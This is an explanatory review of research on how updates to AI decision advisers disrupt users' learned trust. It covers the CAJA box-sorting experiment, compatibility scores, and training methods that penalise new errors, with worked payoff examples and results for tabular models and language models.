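# Reducing the cost of retraining users when an AI adviser changes

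## What users learn about an AI adviser and what an update costs them

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to estimate which patients will return to hospital, lenders use them to judge credit risk, and judges use them to predict reoffending. People who work with an adviser for months learn where it does well and where it fails, and they follow or ignore its advice accordingly. When developers replace or retrain the underlying model, known as a model update, they can make some of what users have learned wrong, even if the new model is more accurate on average.

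### From a case to a decision

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes working with an AI adviser as a repeating cycle. For each case, such as a patient about to leave hospital, the AI recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The outcome brings some reward or penalty, from which the person learns whether accepting was wise.

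Outside a laboratory, the last step is unreliable. A doctor using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days must wait a month to learn whether a prediction was right. If she puts the patient in a support programme in the meantime and the patient stays well, she cannot tell whether the programme worked or the prediction was wrong.

Over many cycles, the user builds a mental model of the adviser, a set of learned beliefs about when it is right and when it errs. These beliefs concern the adviser's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write the boundary as a function that returns "true" for every case on which the recommendation is correct and "false" for the rest. The mental model is the user's own version of that function, and it may rest on different information from the adviser's. For example, a doctor may know that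 a patient skips his medication, which the hospital's records omit, while the adviser may have test results that she has not seen.

Users need practice to learn when an adviser fails, even when the pattern is simple. In an assembly-line game that Bansal and colleagues ran with online workers, the adviser failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and made another mistake on a red one before she began treating all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. She had immediate feedback on every round and only three visible features to consider.

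### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is the user's stated attitude to the adviser, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, and researchers measure it by how often the final decision follows the advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that drew on studies of pilots, ship crews and plant operators, argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

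Users can also rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they expressed low trust in it, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The study's explanation is that AI scored low on knowledge but high on social ease, whereas social barriers held students back from consulting human experts.

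Users over-rely on an AI adviser when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. Behavioural counts can also mislead, because the simplest measure counts someone as over-reliant even if they had already settled on the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore included a design in which people answer, see the advice, and then may revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies follow reliance over time, which is where the effects of an update would show.

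Recalibration means adjusting trust and reliance to the adviser's new pattern of right and wrong answers. Lee and See distinguish the overall match between trust and capability from functional specificity, which is whether a person's trust tracks the separate functions of a system or only the system as a whole. Functional specificity probably matters more for updates, because a user whose general opinion of the adviser is accurate can still be wrong about the cases that changed.

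### Why developers update, and what an average hides

A model that is not updated gets worse, usually because of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build it and the data it receives in use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people move into a poor district and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more patients come in to ask about it. Developers also update models that have not declined. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) lists additional training data and advances in algorithms and optimisation as the usual reasons.

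How often a model changes depends on how its developers update it. Under what Hatherley calls conventional updating, they fix the model occasionally, when someone notices a fault. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but the updates still come as separate releases. Under continuous updating, new data routinely feeds back into the model.

The newest version is not always the better one. Hatherley points to evidence that extra training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, or accuracy for the worst-served group, and that merely changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. A doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, may get two different diagnoses, and the date of the model does not settle which is right. (Hatherley's term for her inability to tell why they differ is update opacity.)

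An update can make a model more accurate on average but introduce errors where users have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who decides which discharged patients to enrol in a costly support programme. Her AI adviser predicts readmission with 95% accuracy, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a model that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she does not know about the new errors.

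A hypothetical example shows how bad this can get. A doctor has 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. All of the old model's errors are on younger patients, and all of the new model's errors are on elderly ones. The doctor checks every recommendation for a younger patient, always correctly, and accepts every recommendation for an elderly one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 95% | 98% |
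| AI errors among 800 younger patients (doctor checks) | 50 | 0 |
| AI errors among 200 elderly patients (doctor accepts) | 0 | 20 |
| Final decisions that match the advice | 950 | 1,000 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 20 |

Although the AI makes 30 fewer errors, the doctor makes 20 more, because her 800 checks, which used to catch 50 mistakes, now catch none. A hospital that tracked only how often she agreed with the AI would see agreement rise to 100% and might take that for success. The example is deliberately extreme, since real errors rarely divide so neatly by age, but the mechanism does not require such a clean split. In a box-sorting experiment by the same group, a more accurate model lowered the joint performance of people and adviser.

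### The parts of the relearning cost

The relearning cost is everything lost because of an update until the user has recalibrated. Training time is the most visible part. The worker in the assembly-line game needed dozens of rounds to learn a rule with two features, and a doctor whose feedback arrives after a month, if at all, would need far longer. An organisation incurs this cost for each user at every update.

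Extra checking is easier to overlook. The doctor's 800 useless checks come from an outdated belief that the adviser is weak on younger patients. A user who senses a change but doesn't know what it is may check everything, including cases that both versions handle well.

Wrong decisions from outdated trust do the most damage in the example. Users do not reliably notice that an adviser has got worse: *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often kept their trust after an update had reduced performance, and links this to a broader tendency to assume that systems improve. There is also a reason why a perfectly rational user would be slow. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people's beliefs with a standard Bayesian benchmark, in which the expected accuracy of the AI after *c* correct and *f* incorrect answers is

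(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

where *p* is the accuracy the user expected beforehand and *S* is the number of observations that this expectation is worth. Let the doctor have seen 200 elderly patients and no errors, so that *p* is 1 and *S* is 200. The new model is right on 90% of elderly patients. After 50 more of them, five with wrong advice, the formula puts her estimate at 245/250, or 98%. Had she known that the model was new and given her old experience the weight of only ten cases, she would have arrived at 55/60, about 92%. Long experience with the old version slows her down, and it goes on doing so until she learns that there is a new one.

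Real users revise their expectations less smoothly than the formula implies. In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, 240 people each completed 30 trials, in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every trial they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The reported estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials. When it did change, it moved nearly as far as the benchmark implied (a slope of 0.949, where 1 is a full match, against 0.494 over all trials). Biswas and colleagues note that an unchanged estimate may reflect rounding or a small change that the person did not bother to report. The study also concerned ordinary use, not updates to the AI. Still, the 67.3% figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will learn a new error boundary from a handful of outcomes.

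The rest of the cost comes from improvements that users fail to use. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right, given the confidence it displayed. One group saw 60 questions on which the system's confidence was a fair guide to whether it was right. Another saw ten such questions, then five on which the system was confidently wrong, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group went on to bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 for the first group, and earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2, although the system was performing as well as it had at the start.

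Participants' ability to judge when the system was right recovered more than their willingness to bet on it. In a follow-up with nine bad answers, they judged the system correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% afterwards, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. An update that repairs a fault leaves users in a similar position, at least if nobody tells them about the repair. The sessions lasted under seven minutes on average and used made-up questions, so it is unclear how long such caution would last at work.

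### Why not simply retrain everyone

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why teaching users the new error boundary after every update may not always be practical. Developers may update the model frequently, and experts cannot keep giving up time for training. An update can change the model's behaviour arbitrarily, so users may have a lot to relearn. Someone also has to produce a curriculum or a summary of what changed, and Bansal and colleagues think it is often impossible to write one that people can read.

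The paper does not test any of these arguments. The point about frequency is strong under continuous updating and weak for a hospital system that changes every two years. Developers can measure the size of a change before release and, to a degree, control it. The doubt about readable summaries seems the most serious, because if the new errors follow no pattern that a person can state, no course can teach them, even when updates are rare and users are patient. Whether the errors follow such a pattern is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from model to model. Bansal and colleagues regard retraining as a complement to updates that disturb users less.

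### When an update costs little

Some users have hardly anything to relearn after an update. Suppose a user expects the adviser to err on a share *e* of some group of cases, a missed error does harm *L*, and a check takes effort *c*. Checking is worthwhile when *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. The user's estimate of *e* comes from their mental model of the adviser, and an update does harm by making that estimate wrong. If checking takes almost no effort, as when comparing a suggested crossword answer with the crossing letters, the user can check every answer whatever *e* is, and a change of model hardly matters. It also hardly matters when errors are harmless. Easy checks protect only people who make them, however, and Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the mental effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

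An update also disrupts users less if it is compatible, meaning it introduces no errors on cases the old model got right. Users can then safely keep their old habits, and they miss only the improvements they don't use. The readmission doctor has neither protection. Checking the advice takes her a lot of effort, her feedback comes late, and the new errors are in the cases she stopped checking.

Developers and employers can make an update less disruptive for users without fully retraining them. They can train the new model to keep the old model's correct answers. They can send an update notice (a message that the model has changed) or add a change summary, which describes or demonstrates the cases where the versions differ. They can also give users faster feedback on outcomes and better confidence scores, or build interfaces that detect misplaced trust and prompt the user to look again.

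## The box-sorting experiment, in which a more accurate model lowered team performance

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that simplifies the situation of the doctor whose readmission model changes. The researchers hired online workers to sort boxes with an AI adviser, then replaced the adviser with a more accurate one. When the new adviser made errors that the old one had not, the workers' scores fell below the level the researchers projected for people who kept the old adviser.

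### How the game works

The researchers built CAJA, the open-source web game in which one worker slowly learned to override the adviser on small circles. The player decides whether each box-like object on the assembly line is defective. An AI named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. She sees her reward immediately, and then the next object arrives.

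| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Player accepts | gains $0.04 | loses $0.16 |
| Player computes | $0 | $0 |

With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if the advice is more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin is initially right exactly 80% of the time, so a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average. Computing everything also earns nothing, so to make money a player has to learn which cases Marvin gets wrong.

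The program assigns the true labels at random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects. Bansal and colleagues explain that in a real workplace they could not have controlled the AI's performance and might have measured mostly how experienced each expert was. In CAJA, every player can solve every object perfectly at the same price, so differences in score come mainly from how well people know Marvin. The score therefore measures decision quality and includes the cost of checking. The game also records each choice to accept or compute, which directly measures reliance. The researchers report no trust ratings.

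According to Bansal's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, which reprints the study, the researchers told the workers the study's purpose, the payoffs and Marvin's accuracy, but the workers had to discover the error boundary by playing.

### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

Before testing updates, the researchers studied how people learn a boundary that does not change. They wrote each boundary as a logical rule, such as "blue and square", which means that Marvin is wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. Each property in the rule is a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. Different workers got equivalent rules with different features, so that one eye-catching colour could not decide the result. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter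 from the data to filter out spam.

Workers who understood Marvin better earned more. The researchers asked them when they thought Marvin was wrong and graded the replies without looking at the scores. Workers who described the rule correctly earned the most, followed by those who described part of it, then those who were wrong or unsure. This is a correlation, and more attentive workers may have done better at both tasks, but the labels were random, so attention could have helped with little besides learning when Marvin was wrong.

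Scores fell as the number of visible features rose from three to six, because players had more possible rules to consider. They also fell when Bansal and colleagues used two conjunctions ("red and square, or small and circle") instead of one.

The effect of adding literals to a single conjunction is less clear. The workshop version of the update paper states that boundaries with fewer literals are easier to learn. But in the companion study of mental models, Bansal and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of literals when the number of features stayed the same, and they suggest that this is because the errors become more specific. The scores are based on earnings, which measure learning only indirectly, so the two statements need not contradict each other. It remains uncertain whether the task gets harder when a worker moves from a two-literal rule to a three-literal one, as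 some workers in the update study had to.

Random errors made learning harder, especially when they could occur on any object. In three conditions, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that matched the rule and on no others. The share of workers who chose the better action rose over time in all three, and the fitted trend reached 100%. In a fourth condition, where Marvin erred on 85% of matching objects and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%.

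Confusing feedback probably explains only part of that last result. When Marvin errs on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its recommendation on one of those objects earns only $0.010 on average, compared with $0.04 when Marvin never errs there. Workers in the fourth condition therefore had less to gain from finding the rule, which was also harder to see.

Errors can look random to a user because she lacks information that the adviser has. Marvin uses every feature of a box, including its contents, while the player sees only properties such as size, shape and colour. If an update moves errors into cases that only hidden features distinguish, the user has no clear pattern to learn. Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy to take the one whose errors are less random, and to consider doing so even if that model is slightly less accurate.

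Workers can also form rules that are too narrow or too broad. The worker who at first overrode only small red circles had too narrow a rule, and lost $0.16 on every small blue circle she accepted. A worker who distrusts all small shapes has too broad a rule, and gives up $0.04 every time she computes on a small square. The narrow rule costs more per mistake, but the worker sees her score fall and has a reason to revise the rule. The broad rule can last much longer, because computing pays zero whether Marvin was right or wrong.

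### The update after object 75

For the update study, the researchers lengthened the game to 150 objects and, after object 75, replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. They divided the workers into three groups. In one, accuracy rose but the error boundary stayed the same. In the compatible group, the rule describing Marvin's errors gained a third condition, so a Marvin that had erred on all blue squares might now err only on small blue squares. In the incompatible group, the new rule also had three conditions, but it covered objects that the old Marvin had judged correctly.

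Workers learned the original boundary and their performance levelled off. After the update, the incompatible group's score dropped, recovered as workers learned the new boundary, and levelled off again. This group did worse with the 85% adviser than the researchers projected for workers who kept the 80% adviser, while the compatible group did better than the projection. Bansal and colleagues attribute the incompatible group's loss to relearning.

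The projection is the weakest part of this comparison. To draw the no-update line, the researchers extended scores from their earlier experiments, assuming that workers had stopped improving by object 75. If workers would have kept improving, the line is too low, so the incompatible update did more harm than the graph suggests and the compatible update did less good. If workers would have become bored and careless, the line is too high and the opposite is true. The comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups does not depend on the projection. Both groups moved to an 85% accurate adviser at the same point, and both moved from a two-literal rule to a three-literal rule, so neither accuracy nor rule length explains the gap between them.

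Neither the workshop version nor the dissertation chapter gives the number of workers in each group, how they were assigned, a significance test, or the size of the drop. The graph shows the direction of the result, but readers cannot judge its precision. The chapter says the earlier studies excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, but it does not say whether this one did. If it did, the exclusion may have removed some of the people whom the incompatible update hurt most, so the published drop may be too small.

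The workers had heard Marvin's accuracy at the start, but it is also unclear from the accounts whether anyone told them at object 75 that Marvin had changed or that its accuracy was now 85%. If the researchers said nothing, the drop shows the harm from an unannounced update, but if they announced the new accuracy, it shows that doing so does not prevent the harm.

Bansal reprinted the study in 2021 without reporting a new run of it. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) cites the original and also examines how updates to an underlying model affect users, but it uses a different task, so it is not a replication of the box-sorting study. A replication with stated group sizes and a real no-update group would be fairly cheap, because the code for CAJA is public and a session is short. It is also still unclear which errors people can learn to anticipate. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier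 research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### What outdated beliefs cost

The payoffs can be used to calculate what a player loses by acting on an outdated mental model. The figures below are a worked example, not results from the study. They assume that the AI's errors always follow a rule, that the player knows the old boundary perfectly, and that all the new errors fall among objects for which she used to trust the AI's advice.

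Before the update, for every 100 typical objects, the player accepts Marvin's recommendation on the 80 it gets right and computes the other 20. She earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20, or $0.032 per object.

After the update, Marvin errs on 15 of the 80 objects she still accepts. It is now right on the 20 she still computes, but she gains nothing from that. She earns

65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20

or $0.002 per object. Once she has learned the new boundary, she accepts 85 objects and computes 15, which earns $3.40, or $0.034 per object.

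She therefore earns $0.030 less per object than before the update if her beliefs are outdated, and $0.002 more if they are correct. To recover the loss from each object she judges by the old boundary, she has to judge 15 objects by the new one.

Even a player who works out the whole new boundary from a single wrong recommendation would end the game with less than she would have earned with the old Marvin. With errors on 15% of objects, she meets the first one after about seven objects on average. By then she is $0.20 behind and needs 100 more objects to recover, but the game has only 75 left when the update arrives. Over those 75 objects, the more accurate Marvin can add at most $0.15 to her expected earnings, which is less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer.

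The design therefore made some loss very likely for anyone who knew the old boundary and had no warning of the change. The experiment showed that workers did learn the old boundary well enough to be hurt when it changed, and that they recovered within the session, neither of which could have been calculated from the design. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would have gained from the same update, with earnings rising from zero to $0.010 per object.

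The harsh penalty for accepting wrong advice accounts for part of the loss but not all of it. If a wrong acceptance cost only $0.04, the same as the reward for a right one, each outdated object would still take six relearned ones to recover. The location of the new errors matters more. Let *s* be the share of new errors that fall among formerly trusted objects. With the original payoffs, a player who keeps to the old boundary earns

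$0.032 − $0.030 × *s*

per object. If half the errors are in trusted territory, she earns $0.017. If none are, the update is compatible and she earns $0.032, as she did before.

### What a notice is worth

Suppose the developers of the incompatible update announce that Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, and nothing else. A player who concludes that her old rule no longer holds, and has no new one, can do no better than accept everything. She earns

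0.85 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.010

per object. That is five times what she would earn with outdated beliefs and less than a third of what she earned before the update. She may not even get that much. A higher accuracy figure gives her no particular reason to drop the old rule, and if she takes it to mean the same Marvin with fewer faults, she carries on as before and earns $0.002.

If a notice identifies both the new errors and the repaired ones, she earns an average of $0.034 per object from the start. If it lists only the new errors, she will compute on those 15 objects and also on the 20 that Marvin now handles correctly. She then earns $0.026, less than she made with the old, weaker model. With experience alone, her earnings may also stay at $0.026. She learns of new errors when they cost her $0.16, but computing on a repaired case still pays zero, so she discovers the repair only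 if she compares the computed answer with Marvin's advice.

With a compatible update, all 15 errors fall among the 20 objects that the player already distrusts.

| What the player does after the update | Earnings per object, incompatible update | Earnings per object, compatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old boundary | $0.002 | $0.032 |
| Accepts everything | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| Avoids the new errors but still distrusts the repaired cases | $0.026 | $0.032 |
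| Follows the new boundary | $0.034 | $0.034 |

The update is harmless here, but the accuracy-only notice can do harm. If the player responds by abandoning her old rule and accepting everything, her earnings fall from $0.032 to $0.010. The notice would have the same wording for an incompatible update, so she can't tell from it which kind she has. If her only options are to keep her old rule or accept everything, she should switch only if she thinks the update is more than 73% likely to be incompatible.

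Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty without describing the new boundary, by adding one sentence that states whether the new version makes errors on cases the old one got right. The player would then know whether her habits are still safe. If the update is compatible, that sentence provides almost all the available benefit, since a full description would add only $0.002 per object. If it is incompatible, she would know that she needs the description, which is worth $0.032 per object compared with carrying on as before. A developer with limited time should prioritise describing incompatible updates, or making them less incompatible by penalising new errors during training, as the same paper proposes.

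These values are upper limits because they assume that the player reads the notice, believes it and applies it without mistakes. Only experiments with real notices can test that assumption. The notice also helps only until the player would have learned the new boundary without it, which may take a few dozen objects in a game with instant feedback and a rule that is quick to learn.

### From boxes to patients

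Immediate feedback makes it much easier to recover from an update in the game than in most workplaces. If a player found out whether each decision was right only 100 objects later, she would judge at least 100 objects by the old boundary before seeing any evidence against it. After relearning the boundary, she would need to judge 1,500 more objects to make up the loss. The readmission doctor is in a similar position, and the developer may well release another update before she has made up hers.

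In another respect the game is harsher, because the labels are random and players can't use their own judgement. A player can't tell from a blue square that Marvin's answer is odd, whereas a doctor may well notice that a prediction of low risk makes no sense for a frail patient, whatever she believes about the adviser. Bansal adds that knowing the error boundary matters less if people's own expertise grows until the machine has nothing to contribute. However, checking is more reliable in the game than in practice, because the compute button never fails and a doctor who examines a case herself can still get it wrong.

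CAJA also reduces reliance to a choice between accepting and overriding advice. Many professionals treat advice as one consideration among several, and an update might shift their judgement slightly on many cases without reversing any decision. In 2019, Microsoft described the platform as in an early phase, with plans to add explanations and users of varying expertise. Bansal also calls studies that combine people's own problem-solving with learned trust a promising extension.

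The simple error rules may be the main limit on how far this result generalizes. Marvin erred on every object that matched a short rule and on no others, so workers could learn precisely when it would be wrong. The update could hurt them only because they had learned this. When errors also occurred at random outside the rule, workers barely learned the rule. People who use such an adviser earn less to begin with, but they also have little knowledge for an update to invalidate. An incompatible update should therefore do the most damage where the old adviser was predictable and its users knew it well.

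## Training the new model to keep the old model's correct answers

The workers in the box-sorting game lost money because the new Marvin made mistakes on boxes where they had learned to trust the old one. Developers can prevent some of these mistakes before release by training the new model to answer correctly wherever the old one did. Users then have less to relearn, even if nobody tells them about the change.

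### The compatibility score

Few real updates are fully compatible, so developers need to measure how close an update comes. Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps:

C(h1, h2) = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Here h1 is the old model and h2 the new one. A score of 1 means that the update is compatible. Take ten cases:

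| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| New model | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

The old model is right on seven cases and the new one on eight. They are both right on the same five cases, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. Another new model could also get eight right by keeping all seven correct answers and correcting case 8, and it would score 1. The two new models are equally accurate, but the first makes two new errors that users would have to discover.

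How much those two errors matter depends on the user. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new model is right in every case where she trusted the old model and the old model was right. Despite its score of 0.71, this update is locally compatible for someone who trusts the adviser only on cases 1 to 5, but someone who trusts it only on cases 6 and 7 now gets a wrong answer in both. Tracking each person's beliefs may be too difficult for a developer with many users, so the score counts every case equally.

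A high score is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In the earlier example of the doctor using readmission predictions, the old model was right on 950 patients and the new one was wrong on 20 of them, for a score of 930/950, or 0.98. All 20 were elderly patients whose recommendations the doctor no longer checked.

### Penalising new errors

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. A common choice is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Since this formula contains nothing about the previous version, a model can lower its loss by swapping one set of correct answers for another. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

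Lc = L + λ × D

Developers train the new model to minimize L + λD, where L is the ordinary loss, D equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on the rest, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, so that L is about 1.20. If the old model got the case wrong, the total is also 1.20. If the old model got it right and λ is 2, the total is 1.20 + 2 × 1.20, or about 3.6. This is the same as giving each case the old model got right a weight of 1 + λ, so developers can use the method with any training procedure that accepts weights on individual cases.

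Two other versions of dissonance reward the new model for resembling the old one. Imitation compares the two models' probabilities on every case, which teaches the new model the old one's mistakes along with its successes. Strict imitation compares them only where the old model was right. Penalising new errors gave the best results on all three datasets tested.

Full imitation did worse because it also copies the old model's wrong answers. Strict imitation copies only the correct answers, but it also copies the old model's confidence in them. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.55, strict imitation pulls the new model towards 0.55, whereas the new-error penalty keeps pushing it towards 1. Imitation is a standard way to train a small model to copy a larger and better one. Here the model being copied was the worse of the two, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the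 poor results to its badly calibrated probabilities, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right.

### How many correct answers ordinary retraining loses

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the problem arises under the ordinary loss, with no special penalty. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers used both logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

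| Model type | Task | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

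Every new model was better on average, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old model had got right. The lowest and highest compatibility scores both came from the hospital mortality task, so a developer has to measure compatibility rather than infer it from the task or the size of the improvement.

The published scores are probably worse than what users of a mature adviser would face. Suppose the old model is right on a share *a* of cases, and the new model keeps a share C of those correct answers. The update then introduces new errors on *a* × (1 − C) of all cases. To keep overall accuracy from falling, it must fix at least as many of the old model's errors, which make up only 1 − *a* of cases, so *a* can be at most 1/(2 − C). A score of 0.40 is therefore possible without a loss of accuracy only if the old model was right at most 62.5% of the time. (AUC can rise while accuracy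 falls, so the published figures don't show whether accuracy fell here.) If an adviser is right 95% of the time and an update does not make it less accurate, the score must be at least about 0.95. Few doctors would also have built firm habits around a model trained on only 200 patients.

The researchers then retrained with dissonance and varied λ. For logistic regression, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance, but each further gain reduced performance more. A high λ lowers performance because it gives relatively little weight to the old model's mistakes, which are where the new model could improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers plot performance against compatibility for their own system and choose a point on the curve based on how easily users can learn the error boundary and how harmful disruption would be. Because the first part of the curve is flat,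 a developer who currently ignores compatibility can probably get some of it with little loss of performance.

### Weighting each user's own cases

Using the same penalty for every user preserves correct answers on cases that a given user may never see. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her AI adviser's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%. She needs a model that puts more weight on the cases she handles.

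Their objective has four parts: the ordinary loss on everyone's cases, the ordinary loss on one user's past cases, and a dissonance term for each. They switched these parts on or off to produce eight personalised models and a baseline equivalent to the general method. For each user, they picked the model that did best on a held-out portion of that user's history, then tested it on another portion. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against compatibility, so a larger area means the developer gives up less accuracy for the same compatibility.

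| What the model predicts | Whose cases got extra weight | Average gain in area | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' answers (ASSISTments data) | Individual students | 22.7% | −5.6% to 307.3% |
| Students' answers (EdNet data) | Individual students | 21.3% | −12.1% to 80.1% |
| Income above $50,000 | Family role, such as "wife" | 12.7% | 3.9% to 60.5% |
| Reoffending | Defendants' race | 4.7% | 0.7% to 10.6% |

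The averages depend heavily on large gains for a few people. Three of the ten students in each education dataset did worse than under the general method, and the median gains were about 10% and 4%. Gains tended to be larger for ASSISTments students whose history differed more from everyone else's, which makes sense because the general penalty already protects the right cases for a typical user. Short histories were a problem. One EdNet student had 193 records, and a model trained on those records alone did 156% worse than the baseline, but the selection step avoided it and chose one that did 2% better.

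The "users" in these tests were the people whose behaviour the model predicted, and none of them was using an adviser to make decisions. The data can therefore show that personalised weighting protects a chosen set of cases, but not that a doctor with her own version of the model would make better decisions. Martinez and colleagues also shuffled each user's history before dividing it, because the method needs future cases to resemble past ones. If a doctor moved to another ward, her model would be fitted to her previous patients.

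Personalisation creates another problem when users share cases. Hatherley describes a doctor who uses the same diagnostic system at two hospitals. Each hospital has updated its copy on local data, so the doctor gets different diagnoses from identical findings. Personal updates could do the same to two doctors in one hospital, and each would have to learn that her colleague's experience of the adviser no longer applies to her own copy.

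### Limiting regressions in language models

In language model research, a negative flip is a correct answer that becomes wrong after an update. Researchers calculate the flip rate in two ways. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model answered correctly, which gives 1 − C. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) divide it by the total number of cases. The ten-case example has a flip rate of 29% by the first method and 20% by the second.

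Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a general language model changes after a company has adapted it to one task with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The company then has to train a new adapter. The researchers trained the new adapter normally and then continued with a second objective. Where the adapted model predicted the next word fragment correctly, they trained it to match the new model's probabilities, and where it was wrong, the old model's.

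| Update | Test | Accuracy, old model | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, compatible training | Flips among all cases, ordinary → compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (language understanding) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
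| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

In the first row, average accuracy barely moved, yet about one answer in ten went from right to wrong. Compatible training cut those flips by 41%. Total errors fell by 24%, so the model's overall improvement explains only part of that reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the final model combines what both versions had learned. The last row shows the limit of the approach. The old model got almost everything wrong, and learning from it lowered accuracy without preventing many flips.

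This method imitates the old model even where the old model was wrong, an approach that did badly in the 2019 tests. On another dataset, however, it cut flips by 34%, compared with 20% for matching the old model only where it had been right. The old model's quality probably explains why imitation did better here than in 2019. Llama 1 was as accurate as Llama 2 on this dataset, whereas Bansal's old models were trained on 200 examples.

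Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that if the new model can't be right, it may as well make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have developed ways of coping with it. This seems plausible for someone who edits the output, such as a lawyer who knows that a summariser always drops dates. Repeating the old mistakes matters less to someone who ignores the advice on the cases the model gets wrong and does that work herself.

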